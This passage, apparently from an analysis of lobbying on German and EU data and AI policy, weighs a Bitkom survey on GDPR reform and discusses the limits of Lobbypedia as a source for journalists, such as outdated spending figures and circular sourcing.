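Duffy gives particular attention to Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. In September 2025, at an award ceremony for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Wildberger promised to give AI "the training data it needs" and added that this should respect authors and the integrity of knowledge. Duffy concludes from the government's later actions that OpenAI's interests came first, but a minister who believed that German companies also needed more data could have said and done much the same.

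Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), published in September, a month before the study, gives some evidence of that wider demand. Nine in ten companies wanted reform of the GDPR and its supervision. They complained most about documentation duties, and half said data protection was holding back their use of AI. Bitkom lobbies for the companies that would benefit from reform, and companies' reports of an obstacle don't show how much it hinders them. Still, the survey makes it harder to attribute the whole package to a handful of American firms. But it doesn't show whether the companies wanted the particular changes that Meta and Google wanted, since a company tired of paperwork may not favour a narrower definition of personal data.

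### Limits of the wiki as a source

The main practical risk in using a Lobbypedia entry is that it may be out of date. All five organisations in the table above updated their register records between June and August 2026, under threat of fines, but Lobbypedia entries have no update deadline. Spending figures go out of date especially fast. LobbyFacts' band for Meta in 2023 ends just below ten million euros, while *Call to withdraw Aura Salla's appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus*, a letter from February 2026, puts the company's annual budget above that. A reporter who copied the older figure from any secondary source would understate Meta's current spending. A wiki page's version history gives the date of the last edit, but that edit may have fixed only punctuation and left a three-year-old figure unchanged.

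Lobbypedia is in German, while much of the debate on the AI Act takes place in English. Machine translation has made its entries easier to read, but a journalist in Brussels who searches in English may never learn that a relevant entry exists.

Many facts about careers and informal contacts reach the public only through the press, so an entry on them can be no more reliable than the articles it cites. This creates a risk of circular sourcing, in which a reporter takes a claim from the wiki without naming it and a wiki author later cites the resulting article as confirmation. Readers would then see two sources where there was only one. There is no documented case of this with Lobbypedia and AI policy, but a milder form occurs in the campaigns around it. The letter about Salla, which the two groups co-signed, cites their own January study as support. Readers can see the connection if they follow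 the references, but they will be misled if they count the letter and the study as independent evidence.

In 2026 the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy published a lobby map, built from register data, that avoids some of these problems. Its makers can update it whenever lobbyists file new declarations, and it can cover every registered company without anyone having to write an article. But it also reproduces any gaps or understatements in those declarations. For a reporter working on Bitkom, the map is a better starting point for current connections between registered lobbyists, while the wiki is better for events before 2022 and for the careers of the people involved.
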